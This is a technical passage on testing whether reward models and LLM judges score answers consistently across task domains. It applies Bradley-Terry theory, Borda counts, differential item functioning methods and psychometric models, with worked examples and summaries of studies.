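H(p) is the entropy of the label, which doesn't depend on the scores, so training can only reduce the second term. That term is the divergence between the true and fitted probabilities, summed over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs. Minimizing it gives what is called a projection, the closest point to the data among those the Bradley-Terry model can reach. The weights affect which errors remain only if the model can't fit perfectly, because a perfect fit makes every divergence zero.

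Suppose that answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. For every pair, 46% of annotators recognise the better answer and the rest choose at random, so the better answer wins 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. If score differences represent log-odds, no set of scores can fit all three pairs. When A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, A must score 2 higher than C, which predicts that A wins 88% of the time instead of 73%. The best-fitting scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer sends to annotators.

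| Pairs in the data | Fitted gap, A to B | Fitted gap, A to C |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C equally often | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| All three equally often | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| Almost only A–C | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The gap between A and C doubles from the last row to the first, even though the answers and annotators are the same. If a coding dataset mostly paired answers of similar quality and a writing dataset mostly paired good answers with bad ones, the reward model could have a steeper slope for code than for writing for that reason alone.

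Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on two sets of artificial preferences that had the same projection, only one of which followed the Bradley-Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the same target in both cases. The fitted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the set that did not. More data would not remove the error in the second case. They also say that the model fits when the developer draws the winning and losing answers independently for each prompt. It may fit poorly when the answers are not independent, for example when someone makes the winning answer by editing the losing one.

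With limited data, the choice of pairs matters even if the model is right. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same small reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested it on general instructions from one of them, UltraFeedback, and counted another reward model's choices as correct. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy, and SHP gave 78%. Two datasets that emphasize safety produced wider score gaps than SHP but gave 74% and 75% accuracy, because their comparisons did not vary enough in the respects that mattered for the test.

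### Hidden contexts and the Borda count

One common reason for a poor fit is that labels depend on information the reward model doesn't receive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity or the instructions they received. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on the combined data doesn't receive the criterion used for each label.

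Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting scores rank answers by their Borda count, which here means the average probability of beating the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a model free to give each answer any score. The core of the proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, raising or lowering r(a) slightly must make no difference, which requires

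sum over b of p(a, b) = sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is proportional to a's Borda count, if we count each answer as beating itself half the time. The right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The small regularisation term in the full theorem doesn't change the order.

The ranking can be surprising. In an example from Xing, A beats B and C about 60% of the time each (log-odds of 0.4), while B beats C about 88% of the time (log-odds of 2).

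| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.98 |
| B | 40% | – | 88% | 64% | 1.11 |
| C | 40% | 12% | – | 26% | 0 |

A reward model can rank answer B first even when a majority prefers answer A to both B and a third answer, C. Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such winners among the defects that reward models inherit from the Borda count. In this example, A would rank first if the comparisons did not include C. An answer's score therefore depends partly on the other answers in the data, which differ from one domain to the next.

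Borda counts also don't measure how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from leaving the grants out and 20% gain 10 units from including them. Including them gives an average benefit of 2 units, compared with 0.8 for leaving them out. But each user reports only a preference, so leaving them out wins 80% of comparisons and scores 1.39 points higher. Averaging users' ratings of the benefit would have favored including the grants.

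The better story may win 62% of comparisons because the two stories are nearly equal in quality, because the annotators are careless, or because careful annotators have opposite tastes. The log-odds are 0.49 in all three cases.

The analogy with voting is inexact. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless answers and changes as developers collect data. The theorem also assumes that all pairs of answers are compared equally often, which is far from true of real datasets, where each answer appears in only one comparison. The theorem describes the scores that minimize the loss, and an actual reward model's scores may differ from them.

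### The cycle test and limited attention

Whether any scores can fit a set of preferences is something that a researcher can check. Xing gives the test: add up the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons. Scores exist if and only if every sum is zero. In one direction, this is simple cancellation. If the scores exist, a loop through A, B and C gives

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

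Conversely, if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, we can give one answer a score of zero and give each other answer the sum of the log-odds along a path to it. Every path to an answer then gives the same score. The loop sum isn't zero for the annotators who guess half the time, where 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, or for Xing's example, where 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

Xing's explanation for such failures is that people have limited attention. A subtle factual error may matter a great deal but take effort to find, while a formatting error is obvious. In Xing's model,

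log-odds = default + attention × quality gap

where the default covers influences such as the order of the answers or a liking for a familiar format. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the scores are simply quality multiplied by a constant. If attention varies from pair to pair, the loops generally don't add up to zero.

But passing the test doesn't prove that the scores measure quality. If annotators give a fixed bonus to answers in a familiar format, the bonus cancels around every loop, and the reward model learns the sum of quality and the format bonus.

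Nor can the comparisons reveal which part is which. Choose any qualities you like for the answers and any level of attention for each pair, and set

default = observed log-odds − attention × quality gap

The model then reproduces the data exactly. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any qualities that put each pair in the observed order still fit if attention equals the log-odds divided by the quality gap. For the solutions and stories, the quality gaps could both be 1, with attention of 1.99 and 0.49, or attention could be 1 for both, with gaps of 1.99 and 0.49. This is Allison's problem for each pair, not just each group. Xing concludes that a larger network or more labels of the same kind can't solve it.

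Xing also ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping 32 language models and 15,001 votes after dropping ties and rarely compared pairs. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the total squared size of the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected on average from chance alone (p = .008). A single score per language model therefore does not quite fit, but it comes close. The excess over chance was largest for coding prompts (8.1% against an expected 4.5%), smaller for creative writing, and absent for mathematics. Each domain had little data, however, and even the coding result was not significant (p = .088). Counting ties as half a win for each side also weakened the overall result (p = .06). Combining votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern even if every voter is attentive.

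The items in that test were language models, each with hundreds of votes. Ordinary preference data rarely allow the test, because estimating the log-odds for a pair of answers takes many labels and most pairs have only one. The test also cannot detect differences between domains. No loop of comparisons passes through two prompts, so offsets between prompts don't affect the result. The loops in both domains could also still add up to zero if every log-odds in creative writing were a quarter of its value in mathematics.

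### The best case for invariance

Suppose, then, that everything goes well within each domain: the Bradley-Terry model fits, annotators respond only to quality, and data are unlimited. The learned score is

r(x, y) = c(x) + q(x, y) / s(domain)

This has the form of the psychometric model, with c(x) as the offset and 1/s as the slope. Metric invariance requires labels to be equally consistent in every domain. Developers could in principle achieve that, but the loss does not encourage it. Scalar invariance also requires equal offsets, and the loss does not depend on the offsets. A trained network might still come close to both kinds of invariance because of its architecture or learned features, but preference pairs within prompts could not show whether it had.

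## How to test a reward model for invariance across domains

Scores alone aren't enough to test a reward model for invariance. Within each domain, they provide two statistics, a mean and a variance, but the linear model of the scores has five unknowns: the offset, the slope, the spread of the errors, and the mean and spread of latent quality.

The remedy is to measure each answer in several ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses more indicators than constructs in its factor model. Suppose there is one construct, and the tester sets the spread of quality in the domain to 1. Two indicators are still too few without further assumptions, because they give three numbers (two variances and one covariance) for four unknowns (two slopes and two error spreads). Three indicators give six numbers for six unknowns. Four give ten numbers for eight unknowns,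 so the model can fail to fit, and a failure is evidence that the answers differ in more than one trait.

### Collecting other measurements

Hidden tests can show whether a program works, and people can rate answers on a written scale. Scores from other reward models, or from a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain, can serve as further indicators. Gehrmann points to existing metrics for some tasks and finds that reward models can be inadequate in the domains those metrics cover.

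Indicators of the same kind tend to have the same faults. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses one latent variable, with a slope and an offset for each judge, to explain the log-odds that several AI judges give to one answer over another. It describes that variable as the panel's shared preference, not as the truth. At least one indicator should therefore come from people or objective checks.

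The tester samples prompts from each domain and generates several answers to each with weak and strong language models, so that quality varies widely and the ranges in different domains overlap. The tester then scores every answer with the reward model and all the other measures. The scores should stay in their original units, because standardising them within each domain would erase the differences in offset and slope that the tester is looking for. It also helps to set aside half of the prompts to check findings from the other half.

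Four methods suit such data.

| Method | Data | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | Pairs of answers, with a quality rating for each answer | Different weights on quality or on other features | Relies on a single criterion |
| Bradley-Terry tree | The same, plus other facts about each prompt | Changes in the weights at boundaries nobody chose in advance | Splits too often in large samples |
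| Multi-group factor analysis | Three or more measures of every answer | Different slopes and offsets | Needs anchors |
| Robust DIF estimation | The same | Different slopes and offsets | Can fail if half of the measures are biased |

### Logistic regression on pairs

Educational researchers have used logistic regression to look for DIF since 1990. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, give the usual equation, in which θ is a person's ability, typically estimated from the total score, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other:

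log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

A non-zero β₃ means non-uniform DIF. If β₃ is zero, a non-zero β₂ means uniform DIF.

For a reward model, the outcome is which of two answers to a prompt gets the higher score, and differences between the answers take the place of ability:

log-odds that the first answer wins = w₁ΔQ + w₂ΔL + D × (v₁ΔQ + v₂ΔL)

Here ΔQ is how much better the first answer is according to the criterion, ΔL is how much longer it is, and D is 0 for code and 1 for chat. The weights w apply to code, and the interactions v are added to them for chat. The tester can add other features, such as formatting, in the same way. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this kind of regression for AI judges, with terms for the order of the answers, a judge's affinity for particular language models, and relative verbosity.

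The test has four steps:

1. Pair up answers to the same prompt and record which one the reward model scores higher.
2. Fit the regression with the same weights in every domain, leaving out the interactions.
3. Fit it again with the interactions. Twice the gain in log-likelihood is the test statistic, which the tester compares with a χ² distribution that has one degree of freedom for each added interaction.
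4. Convert the weights into win rates, to see how much the differences matter.

The regression weights below are invented for illustration, and the criterion is a human rating in points. Length is measured in standard deviations calculated across both domains together, because using a separate unit for each domain would make the weights incomparable. The last two columns are for an answer that is rated one point higher than its rival and is two standard deviations shorter.

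| Domain | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Log-odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Chat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 | 40% |

The interaction between domain and quality is −0.6. An extra point of quality raises the log-odds half as much in chat as in code, which violates metric invariance if a point means the same in both. But this result alone doesn't rule out Allison's problem. If features missing from the regression had a larger influence in chat, every weight there would shrink by the same factor, so the weight on length would also halve, from 0.1 to 0.05.

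Instead, the weight on length rises from 0.1 in code to 0.5 in chat, so the interaction between domain and length is +0.4. No common factor can halve one weight and multiply the other by five. If two answers have the same rating but one is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer wins 52% of the time in code and 62% in chat.

Dividing the quality weight by the length weight within each domain cancels any factor common to both. In code, one point of quality makes up for 12 standard deviations of length, but in chat it makes up for only 1.2. For a formal test, the tester can fit a model in which the chat weights are the code weights multiplied by a single constant. If that model fits as well as one with separate weights, a difference in consistency between the domains could explain the whole result.

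The length interaction may not be a fault in the reward model, because longer chat answers may be more thorough and the human ratings may give too little weight to thoroughness. Wallin and Huang (2026) warn in *Differential Item Functioning* that groups can appear to differ when the matching variable leaves out part of the construct, even though a fuller model would be invariant.

A reward model also gives the size of each score gap, which a record of wins omits. Ordinary linear regression of the gaps on ΔQ and ΔL uses this information, and its coefficients don't shrink when unexplained variation grows. This removes Allison's problem from this step, but not from the labels the developer used to train the model. Running the logistic regression on those labels too would show whether the interactions were already in the training data.

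### Why an offset needs comparisons across prompts

The regression on pairs has no counterpart to β₂, the term for uniform DIF. Suppose a tester adds a constant α and a main effect of domain δ:

log-odds that the first answer wins = α + δD + w₁ΔQ

Now swap the two answers. ΔQ changes sign but D doesn't, because both answers belong to the same domain. The log-odds must change sign too, since the answer that was first is now second:

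−(α + δD + w₁ΔQ) = α + δD − w₁ΔQ

This gives α + δD = 0 in every domain, so both α and δ are zero. In randomly ordered pairs, the estimates will differ from zero only by chance, even if the reward model adds ten points to every coding answer. People and AI judges who see both answers at once may favour whichever comes first, making α nonzero. But a difference in α between domains would be a difference in position bias, not in the offset.

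*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the same limit in surveys. When 303 students in Vienna compared universities for a semester abroad, a model could include whether a student spoke Spanish, because this affected the appeal of Barcelona in particular. It could not include a student's age by itself, because a term that is the same for both universities cancels out. Two people can also report identical preferences even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

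To test an offset, the tester has to use the scores themselves and a criterion that applies across prompts:

score = β₀ + β₁Q + β₂D + β₃QD + error

For answers with the same rating Q, the expected score in chat exceeds that in code by β₂ + β₃Q. If β₃ isn't zero, this difference varies with Q, so the tester should report it at several ratings. Both domains need answers at each of those ratings. If all the code answers are rated above 3 and all the chat answers below 3, the estimated difference is an extrapolation.

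The criterion could be the chance that a well-informed user would accept the answer unchanged. Alternatively, people could compare answers to different prompts and say which one did its own task better. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt's answers form a separate cluster, and comparisons across prompts connect these clusters. Similarly, in Cattelan's example, two taste tests become comparable if at least one drink appears in both.

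The estimate's precision depends mainly on the number of prompts, because each prompt can have its own offset. If these offsets have a standard deviation of 2 points within each domain, the difference between domains has a standard error of at least 0.28 points with 100 prompts per domain, however many answers the tester collects for each prompt.

### Bradley-Terry trees

In a regression the tester has to choose the domains, but a reward model's weights might change at some other boundary, such as between short and long prompts. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, developed a way to search for such boundaries among groups of judges. The procedure has four steps:

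1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons in the sample.
2. For each known characteristic of the judges, test whether the model's parameters are stable along it.
3. If they are not, split the sample on the characteristic with the strongest instability, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat the process in each part until there is no significant instability or the parts are too small.

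In their main example, 192 people saw photographs of the six finalists in a German television modelling contest and judged which woman in each of the 15 pairs was more attractive. Age showed the strongest instability (p = .0008), and the best split was at age 52. The younger group then split into regular viewers of the programme and others, and the others split by sex. The regular viewers rated one contestant, Hana, about twice as highly as the eventual winner. People over 52 gave another, Anni, 6% of the total worth, compared with 12% to 21% in the other groups.

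The stability test in the second step requires only one fitted model. For each judge, the tester calculates how the log-likelihood of that judge's choices would change if a parameter went up slightly. If one model suits everyone, these values fluctuate around zero however the judges are ordered. The tester then sorts the judges by age and keeps a running total of the values. If a higher parameter value fits younger judges better and a lower one fits older judges better, the total rises and then falls, peaking near the age that separates the two groups. For an unordered characteristic such as domain, the tester adds up the values within each category instead.

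With a reward model, prompts take the place of judges. Every judge saw the same six photographs, but each prompt has its own answers, so a tester could have the same six language models answer every prompt and treat the language models as the competitors. But a split between code and chat might then mean only that some of the language models are better at code, which is impact. To rule this out, the tester would need to grow a second tree from human judgments of the same answers and compare the two trees.

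A more direct approach is to describe each answer by its features, such as rated quality and length, and look for changes in the features' weights. Strobl and colleagues did not do this, but Cattelan thinks their method could be extended to do it. In the invented example, such a tree should split code from chat if the sample is large enough, even if the tester had not singled out that boundary. Six domains can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so a tree might also show that mathematics belongs with code. However, the tree can't find offsets, because it uses pairs of answers to the same prompt.

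Trees are prone to overfitting. Strobl and colleagues advise a significance level stricter than 5% in very large samples and a minimum size for each group. They also applied the method to the Viennese students, and one of the five final groups, those with good Italian and good Spanish, had only eight members. Its strong preference for Barcelona is plausible but based on very little data. The software package psychotree (*Recursive Partitioning Based on Psychometric Models*) fits Bradley-Terry trees and similar trees for other psychometric models.

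### Multi-group factor analysis

Factor analysis estimates latent quality from what all the measures, including the reward model under test, have in common, so the tester doesn't have to treat one criterion as the true quality. *Comparing Robust Haberman Linking and Invariance Alignment* (2025) gives the version for continuous measures, which suits reward scores. In this version, each measure has its own offset, slope and error in each domain, as in the linear model for a psychological test.

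The tester fits this model to all the domains at once, setting latent quality to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in one of them. The tester then adds equality constraints level by level, as Kieslich and colleagues did. If the fit becomes significantly worse, the tester frees one measure at a time to find out which is responsible. If freeing the reward model restores the fit while human ratings and test results can keep the same slopes and offsets in every domain, the reward model is the most likely cause.

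Ratings that compare only answers to the same prompt are enough to test whether slopes are equal across domains, because subtracting each prompt's average from every measure removes the offsets but leaves the slopes. Testing offsets requires the original levels, so the ratings must also be comparable across prompts.

A tester who fits each domain separately, setting quality to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each, gets numbers that mix properties of the measure with properties of the answers:

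fitted slope = slope × spread of quality

fitted offset = offset + slope × average quality

A fitted slope that is twice as high in code may mean that the reward model is more sensitive to quality there, or that the coding answers vary twice as much in quality. The only way to tell is to compare the reward model with the other measures. If all the fitted slopes double, the answers probably vary more, but if only the reward model's slope doubles, the reward model is probably more sensitive to quality in code.

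### The circularity of anchors

This reasoning requires some measures to work the same way in both domains. The tester has to test for DIF to find these anchors, but that test itself requires anchors. In an example from Wallin and Huang, five items favour one group by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds among people with the same trait level. A researcher who wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor has to subtract 0.8 from every figure and raise the group's average trait level by 0.8.

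| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Group's average trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bias with item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Both rows predict exactly the same responses, so no amount of data can show which is right. If the fifth item were a reward model that favours code and the first three were human ratings, the researcher would conclude that the code was better and that the human raters had marked it too harshly.

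Differences between items don't depend on the anchor. In both rows, the fifth item favours the group by 0.2 more than the fourth does. So a tester without an anchor can show that two reward models treat code differently, but not which one is wrong.

A common approach is to start with every item as an anchor, remove those that show DIF, and repeat until the list stops changing. Halpin (2025) notes in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* that this procedure raises too many false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction. Wallin and Huang add that a stable list does not prove that the remaining items are invariant.

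Research on DIF in comparisons is at an earlier stage. *Developing differential item functioning (DIF) testing methods for use in forced-choice assessments* (Montoya, 2024) describes an approved plan to simulate tests in which people choose between statements, much as annotators choose between answers. The simulation was meant to examine how much harm wrongly chosen anchors do, but only for uniform DIF.

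### Robust estimation without chosen anchors

Halpin's alternative is to let each item give its own estimate of the difference between the groups, and then look for outliers. The tester fits the factor model separately in each domain and calculates for every measure

Y = (fitted offset in domain 1 − fitted offset in domain 0) / fitted slope in domain 1

If a measure is free of DIF, its Y equals the difference in average quality between the domains, in units of the spread of quality in domain 1. All such measures should have the same Y, apart from sampling error. Halpin derived the method for yes-or-no items and two groups, but the formula for Y also holds in the linear model for continuous scores. A similar calculation with the ratios of the fitted slopes tests for differences in slope.

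Next, the tester computes a weighted average of the Y values. A measure gets less weight the farther its Y value is from the average, and no weight once the difference is significant. Because the weights and the average depend on each other, the tester recalculates them in turn until they stop changing. Measures that end up with zero weight show DIF.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five measures put the average coding answer 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35 and 1.20 standard deviations above the average chat answer, each with a standard error of 0.05. Their plain mean is 0.49, more than two standard errors from each measure, so all five would look biased. If the calculation starts from the median, 0.33, the last measure gets no weight and the average settles at about 0.32. If the last measure is the reward model under test, it favours code by about 0.9 standard deviations of quality.

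The method doesn't require the tester to choose anchors, but it assumes that most of the measures are sound. Halpin proves that the estimate stays within bounds as long as fewer than half of the items show DIF, but describes this kind of guarantee as quite weak. If the five figures had been 0.30, 0.33, 1.15, 1.20 and 1.25, the method would have flagged the first two. That could easily happen if the first two were human ratings and the others were reward models trained on similar data. Reward models should therefore not make up the majority of the measures.

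Even in questionnaires, a tester can't assume that most measures are sound. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had language models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire in the role of particular people. When the models worked from the people's demographics, 22 items had significantly different slopes for DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it. With a different kind of background information, 23 items differed between gpt-oss-120b and Gemma. Both counts are corrected for testing many items at once, and a tester who compares many domains or features also needs such a correction.

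For more than two domains, *Comparing Robust Haberman Linking and Invariance Alignment* tests related methods that also treat DIF as a set of outliers. It notes that they generally work better when the biases are large and there are many items. A small bias in one of five measures is hard to tell from sampling error, so it can end up in the average.

### Errors in the criterion

Human ratings can be harsher in one domain than in another. For example, a reward model might be perfectly invariant, with a slope of 1.2 in every domain, while raters mark chat answers half a point too low. A chat answer rated 3 is then as good as a coding answer rated 3.5, so the model scores it 0.6 higher than a coding answer rated 3. In the regression, this difference would look like a failure of invariance in the reward model, even though it comes from the raters.

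Raters may also grade each domain on its own curve. Someone who gives a poem four points out of five may mean that it is good compared with other poems. If so, the rating resembles Borsboom and colleagues' basketball item. If a reward model showed no offset against such ratings, that would show only that its scores are relative to each domain in the same way. Raters are less likely to grade on a curve if the same people rate both domains using a written description of each level.

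Random error in the ratings causes a different problem by shrinking the estimated weight on quality. The estimate is roughly the true weight multiplied by the reliability of the rating gaps, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality. If the true weight were 1.33 in both domains and the reliability were 0.90 in code and 0.45 in chat, the estimates would be about 1.2 and 0.6, as in the invented example. The reward model would be equally sensitive to quality in both domains, but the estimates would differ because the raters were less consistent about chat.

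The error can also inflate the weight on length. If longer chat answers tend to be better, length will stand in for some of the quality that the noisy ratings miss. The tester can estimate the ratings' reliability by having two people rate each answer independently, then correct the weights or use both ratings as indicators in a factor model.

None of these checks can prove that a criterion is unbiased. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis with different anchors, matching variables and assumptions. If the length interaction appears with expert ratings, ordinary users' ratings and rubric scores, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one criterion.

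### Sample size and effect size

An interaction of the same size can be significant with many pairs but not with few. In the invented example, suppose the quality gaps have a standard deviation of one point and every pair comes from a different prompt. With 100 pairs per domain, the standard error of the quality interaction is roughly 0.36, so an interaction of −0.6 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. With 500 pairs per domain, the standard error is about 0.16, and the interaction is clearly significant. Several pairs from one prompt contain less information than the same number from different prompts, so the tester should cluster standard errors by prompt.

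A non-significant result is weak evidence of invariance. Cichrová and colleagues simulated tests with samples of 100 to 10,000 people, and logistic regression missed 24% of the items with uniform differential item functioning (DIF) and 47% of those with non-uniform DIF. They advise against using most effect size measures for non-uniform DIF with samples below 500, and some with samples below 1,000.

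Very large samples have the opposite problem: even a trivial difference between domains can be statistically significant. A reward model can easily score millions of answers, so the tester can collect a sample this large if the criterion is also easy to apply. With 50,000 pairs per domain, the standard error in the example falls to about 0.016, so an interaction of 0.04 would be significant. But that interaction would change the chance of winning for an answer one point better by at most one percentage point.

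Small errors in the matching variable also produce false positives in large samples. In one of Cichrová and colleagues' simulations, with samples of 10,000 and strong DIF in a few items, 36% of the items without DIF were flagged as significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. All these false positives had negligible effect sizes.

Cichrová and colleagues treat a uniform difference below 0.43 in log-odds as negligible and one above 0.64 as large, which matches a long-standing convention in educational testing. If one group has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the other group's chance would be about 39% at the lower cut-off and 35% at the upper one. They intend these cut-offs for yes-or-no items and two groups, so the values are only a rough guide for preference pairs. In the invented example, the log-odds for the answer that is one point better and two standard deviations shorter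 differ by 1.4 between code and chat, more than twice the upper cut-off.

They also analysed a survey in which 180,553 adolescents reported how often they had each of eight health complaints. Six of the complaints showed significant uniform DIF between 11-year-olds and 15-year-olds, but for low mood and nervousness it was negligible by every measure of its size. Among adolescents with an average overall score, 70% of the 11-year-olds and 83% of the 15-year-olds reported often having trouble sleeping. Under the older cut-offs, this difference counted as negligible, moderate or large depending on the measure, so a tester should report the win rates as well as any label.

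## Psychometric studies of automated judges

No published study appears to have run a full invariance test on a trained reward model across task domains. But researchers have fitted measurement models to other AI evaluators, mostly language models prompted to grade essays, summaries or social media comments. These studies suggest how much offsets and slopes can vary in practice, and which common checks miss the variation.

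### The many-facet Rasch model

Several of the studies use the many-facet Rasch model. In the form that Sachdeva and Boudol used for ratings of hate speech, the log-odds that a rater chooses category k over the category just below it are

θ − δ − α − τ(k)

- θ is the trait of the text, in this case how hateful the comment is.
- δ is the difficulty of the question. A comment has to be far more hateful before raters agree that it calls for genocide than before they agree that it is insulting.
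- α is the severity of the rater. In this study, a severe rater is one with a high bar for calling a comment hateful.
- τ(k) is the threshold for moving up to category k. If the categories work as intended, the thresholds rise from each category to the next.

Suppose that a comment has a trait of 1, the question has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold is 0. For a rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1, so between these two categories the rater picks the higher one 73% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. Because the model only adds and subtracts these terms, the two raters' log-odds differ by 1 for every comment and question. Each rater is therefore equally strict about every comment and question under this model.

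Researchers test this assumption by also subtracting an interaction term, which is a rater's extra severity towards one question or one group of texts. When the interaction is with a group of texts, it is called differential rater functioning. If the groups were task domains, it would measure how much a rater's severity in one domain differs from its usual severity.

### Similar rankings with different severities

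Sachdeva and Boudol used a dataset of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same questions about 5,990 of the comments. They then built one scale of hatefulness from the human ratings and another from the models' ratings. The two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.916. That figure alone might suggest that the models could replace the human raters.

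But the language models did not use the questions in the same way as people. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated an interaction between each language model and each question. Of the 90 interactions, 30 were significant. All nine language models were more likely than expected to label a comment "hate speech", but they were generally less likely to call it dehumanising, violent or genocidal. For example, about 88% of both people and language models judged one comment about disabled people violent, but 75% of the people also judged it genocidal, compared with 11% of the language models.

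A second analysis comes closer to comparing domains, because it grouped the comments by the people they targeted. There were 14 groups, defined by gender, race, religion or sexuality. Of the 126 interactions between these groups and the nine language models, 82 were significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale implied, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful.

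Sachdeva and Boudol do not state the significance level they used for these counts, and their charts mark results with p-values up to 0.1. Even at that level, chance would produce only about 9 significant results out of 90 and 13 out of 126.

A high rank correlation is compatible with large differences of this kind. Suppose that texts fall into two equally common groups with the same average trait and a standard deviation of 1 in each. A rater makes no errors except for scoring one group 0.88 higher at the same trait level. The correlation between the rater's scores and the trait is then

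1 / √(1 + 0.88²/4) = 0.92

The rater would be useless for deciding which group is worse, but the correlation would look excellent. Biases can also cancel when researchers combine several raters. For example, more capable language models tended to rate comments about Black people more severely than expected, while less capable models tended to rate them less severely.

This point depends only on arithmetic, so it applies fully to reward models. The size of the interactions does not carry over, because the comments were social media posts by people, mostly in English, and the ratings covered one carefully defined trait. The interactions also measure departures from human ratings, so if people underrate hatred towards some group, an accurate language model would appear biased. With thousands of ratings per language model, even small interactions can be statistically significant.

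### The graded-response model

The Rasch model has no slopes, so Choi and colleagues used the graded-response model, which does. The model assumes that a judge's score for an answer rests on a continuous impression, equal to the answer's quality q plus a random error. The error has a logistic distribution with a scale of 1/a, where a is the slope, so a steep slope means small errors. The judge gives a score of at least k if the impression exceeds a threshold b(k):

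P(score ≥ k) = P(error ≥ b(k) − q) = σ(a × (q − b(k)))

For example, if the slope is 2 and the thresholds for scores of 4 and 5 are 0.5 and 1.5, an answer of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4 and a 27% chance of scoring 5. Its chance of scoring exactly 4 is therefore 46%.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed threshold in place of the second answer. Every answer is rated against the same thresholds, so ratings can connect answers to different prompts, which preference pairs can't do.

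Choi and colleagues check a judge in two phases. The first phase tests whether the judge is consistent across the four slightly different versions of its instructions. It has two criteria:

1. For each version of the instructions, take the answers that got the same score and calculate how much their estimated quality varies. Average this over the scores. The result should differ little between versions, with a standard deviation of at most 10% of the mean.
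2. At least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should reflect real differences between answers and not uncertainty in the estimates.

A judge that passes the first phase moves on to the second, which compares its ratings with human ones. One measure compares the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored answers in the judge's ratings with the same gap in the human ratings. The other is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the judge's quality estimates would have to move to match the distribution of the human ones.

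None of the seven language models tested passed the first phase on every criterion, and the results depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o passed on three of four criteria for news summaries but on two of five for chat answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the variation between versions was 3% of the mean for the helpfulness of chat answers and at least 100% on every criterion for images. Reliability was below 55% for all seven models when they judged whether a line of dialogue was understandable.

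The same judge can measure quality precisely in one domain and poorly in another. A reward model with this problem would make larger errors in some domains than in others, which would violate strict invariance. Judges can also be sensitive to the wording of their instructions, but a standard reward model doesn't have this problem because it receives no grading instructions.

The check can't detect constant offsets in a judge's scores. Choi and colleagues fitted the model separately for each judge and dataset, each time fixing the scale by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a judge raised every score by one point, the estimated thresholds would shift and the quality estimates would stay the same. They suggest that a large Wasserstein distance together with a normal spread indicates a lenient or strict judge, but uniform leniency could not produce that pattern.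 Because each dataset has its own scale, a quality estimate of 1.0 for a summary is also not comparable to a 1.0 for a chat answer.

In the second phase, all seven judges' estimates of summary coherence rose steadily with the human scores, although at different rates. Their estimates of the visual quality of edited images sometimes levelled off or fell as the human scores rose. Choi and colleagues interpret the first pattern as the same construct on a different scale and the second as a possible difference in the construct itself. Rescaling might correct the first but not the second. They leave tests for differential item functioning (DIF) to future work.

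### Severity in essay grading

Sunkavalli ran a larger audit and registered its hypotheses before collecting the data. Twelve language models each graded 977 essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The essays were written in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays from four writing tasks.

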